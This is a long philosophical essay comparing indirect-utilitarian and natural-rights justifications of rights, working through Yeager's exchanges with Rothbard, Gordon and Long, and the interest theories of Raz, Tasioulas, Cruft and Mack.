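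It is hard to see how anyone could control such officials, since their work depends on deceiving the public. People aware of the institution would not know whether a convict was guilty or whether to pity him, and they would wonder whether they might be next. Rawls also compared punishment to a system of prices. It deters people because they know the penalty for a crime in advance and can avoid it by obeying the law. Telishment would be like a shop where prices change at random and customers learn the price only after agreeing to buy. In the model, it would increase *C* and also reduce *G*, because a conviction would no longer show that the police had caught the criminal.

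Rawls thought that critics like Carritt had confused two questions. If a boy asks his father why J is in jail, the answer is that J robbed a bank. If he asks why people put one another in jail at all, the answer is that it protects everyone. The judge sentences J for what he did, under a law that legislators wrote for its expected effects. A utilitarian can therefore want judges to punish only the guilty, on the grounds that this rule has good effects.

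This is a good argument against establishing telishment, and it applies to any proposal to give officials a secret power over innocent people. But it doesn't cover a sheriff who secretly frames one man in a country that has no such institution, because *C* may be close to zero if nobody finds out.

### When breaking the rule would do more good

Suppose the sheriff knows that framing the man will save several lives. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" for a utilitarian to keep a rule when he knows that breaking it would do more good. H. J. McCloskey, whom Yeager answers at length, also called this irrational.

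Rawls discusses a similar problem about promises, from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A son makes a promise to his dying father about the estate, and nobody else knows of it. Breaking it in secret can't damage the practice of promising, but most people think it binds him just as much as a public promise would. Rawls answers that the practice doesn't let people excuse themselves by saying that breaking a promise was best on the whole, though it may excuse them if keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences. Similarly, a chess player can't defend a move by saying that the game would be better if the rules allowed it. This describes promising well, but the son might agree that the practice gives him no excuse and still ask why he should follow it this time.

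Yeager mainly replied, as he had to the redhead example, that nobody could know so much. According to Long's review of *Ethics as Social Science*, he later added that a person of good character is unlikely to notice opportunities to do good by violating rights, and that someone who looks for them will tend to get on badly with other people. Yeager thought critics would be presumptuous to condemn a good person who did happen to notice such an opportunity and took it.

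A better reply follows from the model. Each of the 100 officers felt certain that his search would do more good than harm, and 90 were wrong. An officer who feels certain should therefore assume that he is probably one of the 90, unless he has better evidence than the others had. The sheriff should reason in the same way.

But sometimes an official does have better evidence. A utilitarian must then say either that breaking the rule is right, or that keeping it is right even though people will be worse off. If he says that keeping it is right, well-being is no longer his only standard for judging acts. Most indirect utilitarians accept at least a few exceptions. Rawls quotes a slogan from the nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin: "Our rules would be fashioned on utility; our conduct, on our rules." Yet Austin also wrote that in rare cases people should dismiss the rule and calculate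 the consequences directly.

Accepting an exception doesn't mean the law should permit it. If an officer breaks down a door without a warrant and finds a kidnapped child, people may praise him and still make him justify the entry at a hearing. The prospect of that hearing will discourage officers who feel just as certain but have worse evidence.

### Whether the theory collapses into act utilitarianism

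Frey recalls that philosophers produced many versions of rule utilitarianism in the 1960s and 1970s. Critics then argued that these versions "collapsed" into act utilitarianism, or were "extensionally equivalent" to it, meaning that they permitted exactly the same acts. David Lyons gave the best-known argument for this in 1965. The rule "never enter a home without consent" illustrates it. If entering would do more good in some case, a rule with an exception for such cases must be better than the original. After enough exceptions, the rule becomes "never enter a home without consent, unless entering would do more good", which permits the same entries as act utilitarianism.

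The argument works if people always apply the rule correctly, but the officers at the door were already trying to follow that final rule, and they lost 250 units. An exception improves a rule only if people can apply it without too many mistakes, so the best rule for real people differs from the best rule for people who never make mistakes. An exception for warrants is therefore worth adding, but "unless it would do more good" is not.

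Allan distinguishes rules of thumb, which people learn from experience, from rules that a group fixes in advance so that its members can coordinate. A rule of thumb does collapse, because someone who already knows the best thing to do has no use for it. Rules fixed in advance are different, because much of their value comes from other people's reliance on them. For example, nobody could learn why it is good to drive on the left by studying one car on an empty road, because the benefit depends on what other drivers expect.

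McCloskey used Australia's rule about driving on the left as a counterexample, since a driver should break it to avoid a collision. Yeager thought this was a poor debating tactic. A driver who swerves to avoid a crash has no reason to think he may choose his own side of the road on an ordinary day.

McCloskey's other, better argument is that a rule utilitarian who says he follows rules because this does the most good has become an act utilitarian. An act utilitarian could indeed accept almost everything in the model and advise people to respect rights in nearly every case. The two would still disagree about whether the sheriff acts rightly when he really does know better. But when judging institutions, they would usually choose the same courts and police powers, so McCloskey's argument does little to weaken a derivation of institutional rights.

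### Holding rights firmly while knowing why

The proposal asks people to treat rights as settled while believing that rights matter only for their results. Long argues in his review of *Ethics as Social Science* that nobody can do this consistently. Economists distinguish consumer's goods, which people want for their own sake, from producer's goods, which they want for what they can make with them. Indirect utilitarians regard morality as a producer's good but advise people to treat it as a consumer's good.

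In Long's view, a person who comes to value morality for its own sake no longer chooses as a consistent utilitarian. The only alternative Long sees is that the person merely pretends to value it this way, and so is already willing to violate someone's rights if that would ever do more good. Long considers this willingness a character flaw even if the occasion never arises.

But people do come to value things for their own sake while knowing that they are useful. A man may join a choir to make friends, come to love singing, and still see that it has been good for his social life. Utilitarianism is a claim about what makes things good, so it doesn't require everyone to want only the greatest total well-being. People might even produce more well-being by wanting other things.

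Belief is harder to deal with than desire. If the sheriff believes that a right matters only because of its results, he will struggle to find a reason to respect it when he expects that doing so will have bad results. He may feel horror at framing an innocent man, as Mill would expect, but regard the feeling as a useful habit that is misleading him in this case. Long concludes, probably correctly for many people, that people may have utilitarian reasons for adopting moral commitments, but that once they have adopted them they can't regard them as having purely utilitarian foundations.

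Institutions can avoid much of this difficulty by letting legislators debate why defendants should have a right to a fair trial and having judges apply the right without reopening the debate. If a judge is a convinced act utilitarian and wants to make an exception, an appeal court can overrule him. Nobody has to forget why the right exists, because different people discuss its purpose and decide whether a particular defendant has it.

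### Whose happiness counts

Yeager makes one unproved value judgement, that happiness is better than misery. Gordon, in The Mises Review, asks whether Yeager means the happiness of all human beings, of all creatures that can feel, or of only one nation, and whether he includes future generations.

Gordon had once objected that social cooperation can't be used to settle whether abortion is wrong. Yeager replied that in such cases people may have to appeal directly to happiness instead. Gordon thinks this makes the problem worse. Economists can tell fairly easily that tariffs hinder cooperation, but "happiness is better than misery" doesn't settle whether a fetus's interests count. Social scientists can't resolve this by showing which answer would make society happier, because people would first have to decide who belongs to society.

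Mill had a partial answer. Herbert Spencer had argued that utilitarians must first assume that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill replied in a footnote to *On the Connexion Between Justice and Utility* that they assume only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever feels them. This assumption rules out counting only one race or nation. But it is an extra value judgement, since someone could agree that happiness is better than misery yet care only about their compatriots. It also doesn't settle how to count people who will exist only if others decide to have children.

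So Gordon is right that Yeager needs more than one value judgement. But defenders of natural rights have to answer a similar question. Sumner notes in Frey's volume that any natural-rights theory must tie its rights to some natural property, which then determines who has them. Rothbard has to decide whether a fetus or a chimpanzee owns itself, and neither homesteading nor the nonaggression principle settles the matter. Gordon claims only that his arguments, if they succeed, show that Yeager hasn't proved his system superior to its rivals.

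Uncertainty about whose happiness counts barely weakens the argument for a right against police searches or telishment, because most of the people these practices affect are living adults, whom nearly every view includes. But with abortion or animal farming, people have to decide who counts before they can compare the rules.

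## Whether defenders of natural rights rely on well-being

Yeager believed that most people who defend natural rights are utilitarians without admitting it. In his 1985 paper, he asks them to suppose somebody could show that treating rights as inviolable would lead to general misery, while respecting rights only when this seemed useful would make people generally happy. He then asks whether they would still insist on inviolable rights.

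Defenders of natural rights may protest that the supposition is preposterous, because people are happier when others respect their rights. Yeager agrees but still wants an answer. He says that anyone who would give up inviolable rights in this case is taking a broadly utilitarian stance, and he expects that nearly everyone would give them up.

Yeager also finds signs of this stance in the writings of defenders of rights. He calls Rothbard's premise about survival and prosperity a lapse into "tacit utilitarianism". Tibor Machan, a philosopher influenced by Aristotle and Ayn Rand, asked why someone who could live by taking from others should support private property. Machan answered that it is better for that person to live by his own work and trade. Yeager considers this a utilitarian reason too.

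Yeager's third example is the philosopher Robert Nozick, who assumed that people have rights without trying to derive them. Nozick suggested that a patent should last about as long as it would have taken someone else to make the same invention. Yeager is less convincing here, because Nozick's rule is meant to avoid depriving other inventors of something they would have had anyway. A utilitarian would instead ask how long patents must last to encourage useful inventions without keeping prices high for too long.

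### What giving up a right would prove

Yeager's argument has two premises:

1. If inviolable rights caused general misery, their defenders would give them up.
2. Anyone who would give up a principle because it caused enough misery holds it only for the sake of happiness.

If both are true, defenders of rights are utilitarians in substance, whatever they call themselves.

In The Mises Review, Gordon attacks the second premise. People would abandon a moral rule with disastrous results, such as a rule against ever eating, but that doesn't show that happiness is their real standard. Gordon would do a great deal to avoid losing all his money, but making as much as possible is not his supreme goal. Likewise, someone can believe that a right has a moral basis independent of happiness and still think it should give way when it causes enough misery.

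This reply succeeds, because how strong a right is and what justifies it are separate questions. Long, writing for Cato Unbound (2012), lists whether property rights rest on self-ownership and whether they are absolute as separate disputes. Yeager infers what justifies a right from how strong it is. But a woman who would break a promise to a friend to save a stranger's life doesn't keep her other promises only to save lives.

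By the same inference, some utilitarians would count as believers in natural rights. Suppose a utilitarian admits he would not execute the redheads even if the executions increased total well-being. By Yeager's reasoning, he must care about well-being only for the sake of rights, which is absurd.

A better test of whether someone values rights for their own sake is to keep well-being the same and change only whether people respect rights. For example, the residents of two towns could be equally well off even though the postmaster in one secretly reads everybody's letters, never uses what he learns and is never found out. If only well-being matters, the towns are equally good. Someone who thinks the postmaster wrongs his neighbours has a reason besides well-being for valuing their right to privacy, even if that person would let officials open letters to prevent general misery.

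In his 2001 book, Yeager asked whether people who are unwilling to prefer rights to happiness aren't giving up any claim that a rights approach "is distinctive and takes precedence". They do give up the claim that rights always take precedence. But their approach can still be distinctive, since they and a utilitarian would disagree about the postmaster.

The first premise is also doubtful, because some people say they would keep to rights. In Mises Wire's *Rothbard on Suits for Defamation*, Gordon says that if libertarian rights turned out not to have good consequences, "we would have to stick with what libertarian rights require". This is compatible with his earlier reply to Yeager, though it sounds different, because there he argued only that people who would abandon a right at some point can do so consistently. It is unclear, though, whether he would accept *general misery*, which is much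 worse than a lack of good consequences. Rothbard's statement that he would prefer free markets to a more productive despotism leaves the same doubt, because people in a less productive country need not be miserable.

### Aiming at happiness without being a utilitarian

In *Are Teleological Rights Theories Utilitarian?*, a reply to Yeager, Machan (1987) accepts that Yeager quoted him fairly and that happiness is of the greatest importance in his own defence of rights. He objects that Yeager calls every theory utilitarian if it treats morality as a guide to some supremely good end. Yeager did define utilitarianism broadly, to cover any critical examination of social rules and what they imply for happiness, and he cited Hayek's remark that in this wide sense even Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas were utilitarians.

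In Machan's theory, each person has a moral responsibility to achieve his or her own happiness by choice. A free society makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, since people may choose badly. Rights protect people's freedom to try. Machan thinks utilitarians care about how much happiness there is, but don't think it vital that people achieve it through their own choices.

Suppose a wise official could assign everyone a career and leave them slightly more satisfied than if they had chosen for themselves. Someone who identifies well-being with satisfaction would have to call this an improvement, if nothing else changed. Machan would not, because the official would have directed people's lives. His view also makes Yeager's question harder to ask, because people with no control over their lives could not be happy in Machan's sense. But a government that took rights casually might still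 leave most people in control of most of their lives, so Machan can't dismiss the question altogether.

A utilitarian who believes in objective goods might count a self-directed life among the things that benefit people, and so agree with Machan about the official. The two would still disagree about trade-offs. If forcing one woman out of her career allowed five other people to choose theirs, this utilitarian would have a reason to force her. Machan holds that every individual has a right to act without compulsion from others, so the gain to the other five would not justify forcing her.

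The philosopher Hartmut Kliemt agreed with much of Yeager's criticism of natural rights but thought Yeager used "utilitarianism" too loosely. Kliemt (1987), in *On Leland Yeager's Utilitarianism*, reserves the word for theories that consider the consequences for everyone affected and are meant to persuade an impartial judge. A utilitarian assessing American drug regulation would have to consider patients in the United States, employees of drug companies, consumers in India and perhaps the animals used in tests. Machan instead defends property by explaining to each person why living by work and trade is good for that person, so his argument isn't utilitarian in Kliemt's sense. He still has to explain why one person's need to choose gives other people a duty.

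The economist Peter Lewin, in his review of *Ethics as Social Science*, wonders whether "utilitarian" is the right word for Yeager's approach, but he defends the approach. Every reason a person gives either depends on a further value or is the final one. Lewin thinks that people asked to say which rights are natural will eventually mention what serves human happiness, and that if "happiness" is the wrong word, another will have to replace it. But people's final reasons can differ. One person may ultimately condemn torture because it causes pain, and another because nobody is entitled to treat a human being that way.

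Lewin also mentions the objection that such a broad doctrine is empty. If happiness meant whatever a person ultimately values, even someone who would accept general misery for the sake of rights would be a utilitarian. Yeager doesn't count such a person as a utilitarian, so his question only makes sense if happiness is something a person could value less than rights.

### The dispute over libel

Yeager and Gordon also disagreed about what it means when a defender of rights appeals to consequences. Their example was libel. Rothbard thought deliberate libel was grossly immoral but should be legal. In Mises Daily's *Knowledge, True and False*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, he argues that a man's reputation consists of what other people think of him. Nobody can own other people's minds, so nobody owns his reputation, and a liar who damages it has not invaded anyone's property. If Brown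 owned his reputation for making good mousetraps, he could stop Robinson from selling better ones.

Rothbard also makes an argument that he calls pragmatic. Where libel is illegal, people tend to believe accusations because they assume that an innocent victim would sue. Poor people can seldom afford to sue, so readers are more likely to believe lies about them. The poor also keep quiet about rich people's misdeeds because they fear an expensive lawsuit. Rothbard expects that readers would demand more proof if libel were legal.

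Yeager wrote that by making such appeals to consequences, Rothbard "almost" concedes that he can't derive all his policies from a few axioms about rights. Gordon answered in The Mises Review that the appeals only show Rothbard to be less dogmatic than Yeager supposed, and that he can use some utilitarian considerations without surrendering totally to utilitarianism.

Gordon is right about libel, because Rothbard reaches his conclusion before he mentions the poor, and it doesn't depend on what he says about them. In the Mises Institute's text of *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard says that the consequences of pornography are "completely irrelevant" to whether the law should ban it. Yet he studied the consequences of many policies. Gordon describes Rothbard's argument that funding schools through property taxes gave American suburbs a reason to forbid cheap housing, which kept out most black families.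 Readers can find that argument important without sharing Rothbard's view of taxation.

Rothbard's pragmatic argument about libel may well be wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that under a libel law people publish 100 serious lies a year and readers believe 60% of them, so 60 victims lose their reputations. Without the law, people publish 300 lies and readers believe 30%, so 90 victims do. Readers are more sceptical, but not enough to offset the additional lies. Rothbard gave no figures of his own. Caplan argues on Econlib that the internet has made Rothbard's case "stronger than ever", and notes that false claims abound online. But some lies do harm even when few people believe them. In Gordon's example, an enemy falsely calls someone a child molester. A parent who thinks the accusation is probably false may still keep her children away from him.

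Rothbard's appeal to consequences doesn't make him a utilitarian. If evidence showed that allowing libel did more harm than good, Yeager would have a reason to prohibit it, but Rothbard would not.

Gordon has another, weaker argument. Yeager accepts self-ownership and homesteading on utilitarian grounds, so Gordon asks whether these principles imply that libel should be legal. If they do, Yeager seems to have to accept that conclusion, and if they don't, Rothbard's followers can drop it. But Yeager accepts the principles because they generally work well, so he can add an exception where they work badly. Gordon anticipates this answer and says that a follower of Rothbard could also revise the axioms to avoid a sufficiently unpalatable conclusion. Perhaps a follower could, but the example of the redheads makes it hard to imagine Rothbard doing so to make people happier.

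### Where rights give way

People who reject Yeager's inference still have to decide when, if ever, a right should give way. In an essay for Cato Unbound, the economist David Friedman writes that respecting rights is good in itself and also makes the world healthier, wealthier and happier, but that it doesn't override every other value. He would approve of stealing a nickel to stop an asteroid from destroying the world, but he would condemn a serious violation of rights that increased total utility only slightly.

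The table compares a pluralist view like Friedman's with three others and leaves out any wider effects of each act. It assumes the pluralist counts every violation as a separate loss, though Friedman doesn't say he does.

| View | Take $1 from one man because another would enjoy it slightly more | Kill one person to stop two other killings | Steal a nickel to save the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
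| Pluralism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold view | No | No | Yes |
| Absolute rights | No | No | No |

Yeager's question about general misery, like the case of the nickel, separates believers in absolute rights from everyone else, but we can't use it to tell which of the others are utilitarians.

**Absolute rights.** Yeager considered the idea of upholding a moral principle at all costs "foreign to an economist". Long answers, in his review of *Ethics as Social Science*, that economics only requires that people rank their options, and that someone may rank any amount of one good above any amount of another. So the absolutist's position is coherent.

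An absolute ban on killing innocent people is hard to apply, because almost everything people do carries some risk of killing someone. Suppose a trip to buy bread has a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian. If no benefit can justify killing an innocent person, it is unclear how buying bread can justify even a small chance of doing so. An absolutist can reply that very small risks violate nobody's rights, but then has to say how small they must be. Nozick admitted that it is "difficult to imagine a principled way" for the natural-rights tradition to draw this line.

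Yeager gives the example of a man who plays Russian roulette with a cannon on a turntable, which frightens his neighbours even if he never hits a house. As Yeager reads him, Rothbard dismisses such cases by asking whether fear of other people's risky activities could justify any tyranny, and whether a state with power over those activities would be even more dangerous. These worries are sensible, but they are mostly about consequences and don't settle whether anyone may stop the man with the cannon.

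Friedman also objects that absolute property rights sometimes lead to the wrong conclusion. If he fell from his window and caught a flagpole on the floor below, he would have to let go and die when its owner told him to. He couldn't switch on a lamp without permission from every landowner who could see it, because the light would trespass on their land. The absolutist can avoid these results by defining property more narrowly, but needs a reason for doing so other than that the results are bad.

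On the threshold view, a right has its own moral force but can be overridden when enough is at stake. The Mises Institute's *The Futility of Utility*, another column by Gordon, repeats an example from the philosopher David Wiggins. A terrorist threatens to blow up London's Waterloo station at rush hour unless a man fires two shots into a crowd. Someone who holds the threshold view might let the man shoot because thousands of people would otherwise die, but forbid it if the bomb would kill only a few more people than the shots.

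Wherever the threshold is, a critic can ask why it isn't slightly higher or lower. If the man may shoot to save 1,000 people, why not 999? This objection isn't very damaging on its own, since no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. It is harder to explain why there should be a threshold at all. If the lives of 1,000 people matter enough to justify the shots, the lives of 500 presumably matter half as much, so why do they seem to count for nothing against the victims' right?

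One answer is that the 500 lives count but the right outweighs them. In that case the threshold is the point at which the lives at stake outweigh the right, and the view becomes hard to distinguish from pluralism. A defender who wants to distinguish the two views could say that killing one person to stop two other killings is still wrong, even though it would leave fewer violations. But then he has to explain why numbers start to matter at the threshold.

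Another answer is that a right is a claim people can reasonably make on one another in ordinary circumstances, so it was never meant to cover catastrophes. Nozick said something similar about a man who owns the only water left after a natural disaster. Others may take some, or at least need not pay whatever he asks, because property rights are limited from the start. Yeager dismissed the difference between a limited right and an overridden one as "mere word play". But the difference can matter in practice, because the others may owe the owner compensation if they overrode his right and nothing if he never had a right to refuse. Nozick's answer leaves open how bad things must get before the limit applies.

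Yeager has an advantage here, because an indirect utilitarian can at least look for the threshold by asking whether a given exception would make people's lives better. Someone who gives rights a separate moral basis can use the same evidence, but also has to say how much weight the right itself should carry.

**Pluralism.** Friedman has to decide how much a right weighs against other values, and any definite weight leads to a problem that Wiggins raised against utilitarians. In the earlier calculation, executing five redheads in front of a million spectators produced a net gain of 5,000 units. If each killing counts as a further loss of 1,000 because it violates a right, the net gain falls to zero. But with two million spectators, the net gain is 10,000 even after subtracting those losses.

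Friedman could refuse to count pleasure in cruelty more easily than a utilitarian could, because he doesn't claim that well-being is the only standard. But this wouldn't help him object to slavery that made sugar slightly cheaper for millions of customers, since their pleasure isn't cruel. He would have to say that small benefits to many people never add up to enough to justify slavery, which would make his view more like the threshold view.

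He doesn't claim to have a system that settles such cases. He says he has no adequate derivation of his ethical views and can only report his moral intuitions while thinking through what they imply. He also sees no reason why the truth about morality must be simple. But two pluralists who give the same right different weights have little to appeal to except more examples.

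## Grounding each person's rights in that person's own good

Yeager derived rights from how well people in general live under them, which puts one person's right at risk whenever enough other people would gain by violating it. Other philosophers, including Machan in his reply to Yeager, base a right only on the well-being of the person who holds it. If such an argument works, a person can have a right because of what it does for her, without anyone having to add up its effects on everyone else.

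### From an interest to a duty

Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, gives the best-known version of this view. He holds that a person has a right if, other things being equal, some aspect of that person's well-being is reason enough to place others under a duty. He calls such an aspect an interest, so philosophers call his view the interest theory. Wenar (2005), in *The nature of rights*, contrasts it with the will theory, which holds that rights serve to divide up domains of freedom.

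When Maya walks home alone at night, she has a very strong interest in not being attacked. Other people give up almost nothing by leaving her alone, so her interest is reason enough to give them all a duty to do so. Raz thinks this interest grounds several duties, including those not to assault, rape or imprison her. It doesn't ground a duty to protect her from every accident, because that would demand far too much of everyone else.

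For Raz, a right is the reason for a duty rather than another name for it, so people can know that every child has a right to education before they have worked out whether the parents or the community must pay. An old right can create new duties. He thinks the right to take part in politics now obliges governments to publish their plans in advance, because modern bureaucracies are so complicated. A right may also go against its holder's interests. A year in prison might do a particular man good, but he still has a right to be free, because he has that right as a person, whether or not freedom benefits him.

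The phrase "other things being equal" allows competing interests to defeat a right. Raz accepts that people's interest in their reputations may completely defeat a right to libel them, which is the opposite of Rothbard's conclusion. Preda (2024) objects that rights with this condition lose the peremptory force that makes them worth arguing for.

Raz can answer part of this. He weighs competing reasons when deciding whether somebody has a duty. Once the duty exists, it replaces some of those reasons, so a postman with a duty not to open Maya's letters can't reconsider it because he is curious. But Raz denies that rights are trumps over other people's interests, and he sees "nothing essentially non-aggregative about rights". His definition allows a theory that never adds up different people's interests, but doesn't require one.

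### A kidney for a stranger

Tasioulas, in *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, builds on Raz and does rule out the adding. He sets out the argument for a human right in four steps:

1. In a given period of history, having a certain thing serves a basic interest of every human being, such as health, friendship or physical security.
2. Each person's interest in it is important enough to justify duties on others.
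3. Other people can carry out these duties for everyone without excessive burdens.
4. So everyone has a right to it.

Suppose Leah will die without a new kidney and Omar, a stranger, has two good ones. To give her one, he would have to undergo an operation, spend a few weeks recovering and accept a small risk of dying. Leah's interest in getting a kidney easily passes the first step. Tasioulas uses the second to explain why nobody has a right to romantic love, although few things matter more to people. Love given out of duty would lose much of its value. That reason doesn't apply to a kidney, which works just as well whatever the donor's motive.

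The case against Leah's claim therefore has to rest on the burden on Omar, which looks much smaller than hers. Tasioulas says we can't establish a right to other people's organs by showing that it would satisfy more interests overall, because this would treat human beings as mere "locations" for interests. That answers someone who argues from totals, but Leah only needs to compare her life with Omar's few weeks of recovery.

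To resist Leah's claim, an interest theorist has to describe Omar's interests more fully. If Leah has a right to his kidney, other patients presumably have rights to his bone marrow and part of his liver, and he could spend years meeting strangers' medical needs. He also has an interest in deciding who may cut him open, however quickly he would recover. These interests are all his own, so the argument doesn't add up different people's interests. But they limit Leah's claim only because giving up a kidney is such a large sacrifice. If she needed a pint of rare blood and only Omar had it, Rothbard would readily say that Omar owed her nothing, but an interest theorist would struggle to say so.

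Tasioulas strengthens the protection by adding human dignity, an equal moral status that he thinks every human being has and considers no less fundamental than interests. This lets him ignore burdens that arise from moral mistakes. When he asks whether people have a right not to suffer racial discrimination, he gives no weight to parents' outrage that black children attend the same school as their own. He could ignore the spectators' pleasure in the redhead example for the same reason. A utilitarian can't use this reason, because it depends on dignity, not well-being.

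### Rights that serve other people

Some rights don't seem to exist for the sake of their holders. Journalists may have a right to keep their sources secret, but mainly because the public needs the information. Raz says the right protects the journalist's interest in gathering information, and that this interest matters because it serves the public. Cruft (2015), in *Human Rights as Individualistically Justified*, calls this an admission of defeat, citing the philosopher Frances Kamm's point that if the journalist's interest needs other people's interests to support it, it isn't a sufficient reason for the duty.

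Cruft concludes that only some rights are justified by what they do for their holders. His bodily integrity is important enough to justify his right not to be dismembered, whether or not this right serves anyone else. He thinks all human rights have this kind of justification, although an enormous burden on others could sometimes defeat it. But he thinks he has a right to his pen because a system of property serves the common good, since his own interest in the pen is hardly important enough to put everyone else under a duty.

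Cruft's view, if right, is very damaging to Rothbard, who reduces all rights to property rights. A person's right to her body and her right to her wages would then have different justifications, and a tax that served the common good might be compatible with her right to her wages. A subsistence farmer could object that her field matters far more to her than a pen does to a professor. Cruft can agree, because his claim is only about most property rights.

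Cruft has more difficulty with public goods. Nobody could justify vaccinating a whole population just to protect one person from measles. Cruft suggests that the government's duty to vaccinate rests on many people's interests in health taken together. Each of these interests also grounds some rights by itself, such as a right that the government not deliberately infect people. This is sensible, but it means the theory still has to add up different people's interests to justify sanitation and disease control, and probably defence.

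### Justice as part of a good life

Yeager treated respect for rights as a cause of happiness, but Aristotle and other Greek philosophers connected morality and happiness more closely. In his review of *Ethics as Social Science*, Long points out that a means doesn't have to be a cause. If he wears a tie in order to be dressed up, wearing it is part of being dressed up, not a cause of it. He calls this a constitutive means. In the Greek theories he describes, acting justly is part of happiness in the same way.

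In the *Republic*, Plato asks why it is better to be just with a reputation for injustice than unjust with a reputation for justice. Yeager took Plato's answer to be that the truth comes out eventually, if only before the gods. According to Long, Plato explicitly rejects that answer and argues that a just soul is worth having regardless of its rewards.

This helps with the sheriff who could save several lives by secretly framing an innocent man. As an indirect utilitarian, he struggled to explain why he should respect the man's right when breaking the rule would do more good. Aristotelianism gives him a reason even in that case, because committing an injustice would make his own life worse whether or not anyone found out.

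But this explains the sheriff's duty better than the prisoner's right. An explanation of why the sheriff may not frame the prisoner should include what framing does to the prisoner, not only what it does to the sheriff's character. Raz draws the same distinction about animals. If the only reason not to hurt a dog is that people would become the kind of people who tolerate cruelty, they have a duty concerning the dog, but the dog has no right. An Aristotelian can answer that a just person refrains from framing the prisoner for the prisoner's sake. But then the prisoner already has some claim on the sheriff, and the Aristotelian needs to explain where that claim comes from.

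The theory also needs an account of what justice requires. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, so he believed a man could live well while owning them. Someone who thinks justice includes paying for the care of the sick can use Long's distinction as easily as Rothbard could.

### Separate lives

In *A Natural Rights Case for Libertarianism*, the philosopher Eric Mack tries to explain where other people's claims come from. He begins with the idea that each person has reason to pursue his or her own well-being. Jen's well-being is valuable for Jen, but this doesn't make it valuable in a way that gives everybody else a reason to promote it. He imagines three outcomes that give three people different amounts of well-being:

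| Person | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 23 | 25 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 72 | 43 | 28 |

The first has the highest total, the second does most for whoever is worst off, and the third is the most equal. Mack thinks the question of which is best overall has no answer. The first is best for A, the second for B and the third for C. Rothbard said nobody could measure such gains and losses against each other, but Mack's claim would hold even if the units were exact.

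This removes one excuse for sacrificing people without showing that it is wrong to sacrifice them. If no outcome is better overall, none is worse either. Mack says that Nozick passed over this gap, and he tries to fill it with an example. Ben is out walking and breaks a stick by stepping on it, but when he finds a person's neck lying across the path, he steps over it. If he could see no reason to treat the two differently, we would think he was a psychopath. So the fact that another person has a life of her own gives Ben some kind of reason to treat her differently from the stick.

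Mack considers two ways Ben might have to respond to her well-being. He might have to add it to his own and promote both, or he might have to leave her free to pursue it herself. Mack has already rejected the first, because her well-being is valuable for her. He concludes that Ben must not interfere with her, and that her natural rights consist in this requirement.

The stick and the neck show that other people's lives limit what Ben may do. But suppose he passes a pond and sees a floating stick, then a drowning child. He would seem just as defective if he saw no reason to treat these two differently, and here treating them differently means helping the child. Mack accepts that it is almost always good for someone to be the sort of person who would jump in. On that account, Ben's reason to rescue the child comes from Ben's own good, whereas his reason not to break someone's neck comes from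 that person's good. It is hard to see why the two cases should differ so much. Mack also leaves out a middle position, on which Ben might have to leave people alone and also help them when they are in great danger and he can do so without much sacrifice, but would not have to promote everyone's well-being as he does his own.

### Rights to aid

Interests seem to support rights to aid as well as rights against interference. Starving harms a child at least as much as a beating does. Sen (2004) observes in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* that people appeal to human rights against hunger and medical neglect as well as torture. Raz holds that children have a right to maintenance from their parents. Tasioulas thinks his four steps very probably support a right to an adequate standard of living, but not a right to luxury, which nobody could provide for everyone.

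Rothbard objected that a natural right must hold at all times, and that in many periods nobody could have fed everyone. Tasioulas avoids this objection by tying rights to a period of history. He suggests that people may now have a right to fertility treatment, though nobody had that right before the treatment was invented. Such rights aren't natural in Rothbard's sense, but it doesn't follow that they are less binding on people alive today.

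Benatar (1992), in *A Justification for Rights*, also starts from an objective account of well-being but reaches conclusions much closer to Rothbard's. He argues that natural rights are exclusively negative and that some of them are absolute. An account of well-being can't establish this by itself, because illness and hunger damage people's lives as badly as violence does. The argument also needs a premise about conduct, for example that people are more responsible for the harm they do than for the harm they fail to prevent. Many people believe something like this, but few think it removes every duty to help.

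Mack doesn't conclude that property rights are absolute either. He thinks someone caught in a freak blizzard may break into an empty cabin, because a theory that begins with the importance of each person's life can't plausibly imply that she must freeze. Ruth, who would have died without $10 from each of her neighbours, could say she was in the same position. Mack leaves the exact limits of this exception open. He might distinguish between using a cabin oneself and having a town collect money by threats, but he would have to explain why the cabin's owner must put up with a broken door while Ruth's neighbours may keep their $10.

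### Violating one right to prevent five violations

Suppose a gang will murder five people unless Clara murders Daniel. If rights protect what matters most to people, killing Daniel seems to protect it for five people while damaging it for one.

In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick called this sort of reasoning a "utilitarianism of rights". It keeps the structure of utilitarianism but replaces the goal of maximising happiness with that of minimising violations of rights. Nozick thought rights were side constraints rather than goals, so Clara may not kill Daniel even to reduce the number of murders. Course notes from Pomona College apply the same idea to a sheriff who could save ten innocent people from a riot by executing one.

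Mack gives the more disturbing example of Ariel Castro, who kidnapped three young women in Cleveland, held them for years and repeatedly raped them. Mack asks us to imagine that Castro secretly did this to shame the police into searching harder for missing women, and that fewer women were kidnapped and abused as a result. Hardly anyone would think this made his actions permissible.

But constraints are puzzling, as Nozick saw. If violations are so bad, why is it wrong to commit one to reduce their number? The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) points to an argument for rights in his third chapter, though critics sometimes think he just assumed them. A woman who has a painful tooth pulled suffers the pain and gets the benefit herself. A society isn't a person who can accept a loss for its own later good, so Daniel would lose his life and only other people would gain. In Nozick's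 view, killing him for their sake would fail to take account of the fact that "his is the only life he has".

The same is true of each of the five, however. Nozick can say that Clara would be using Daniel but wouldn't be using the five if she let them die. That difference is real, but it concerns what Clara does, not how well anyone's life goes. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) also argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". People's separate lives may be a good reason to limit what others can demand of them without being a reason to rule out every sacrifice.

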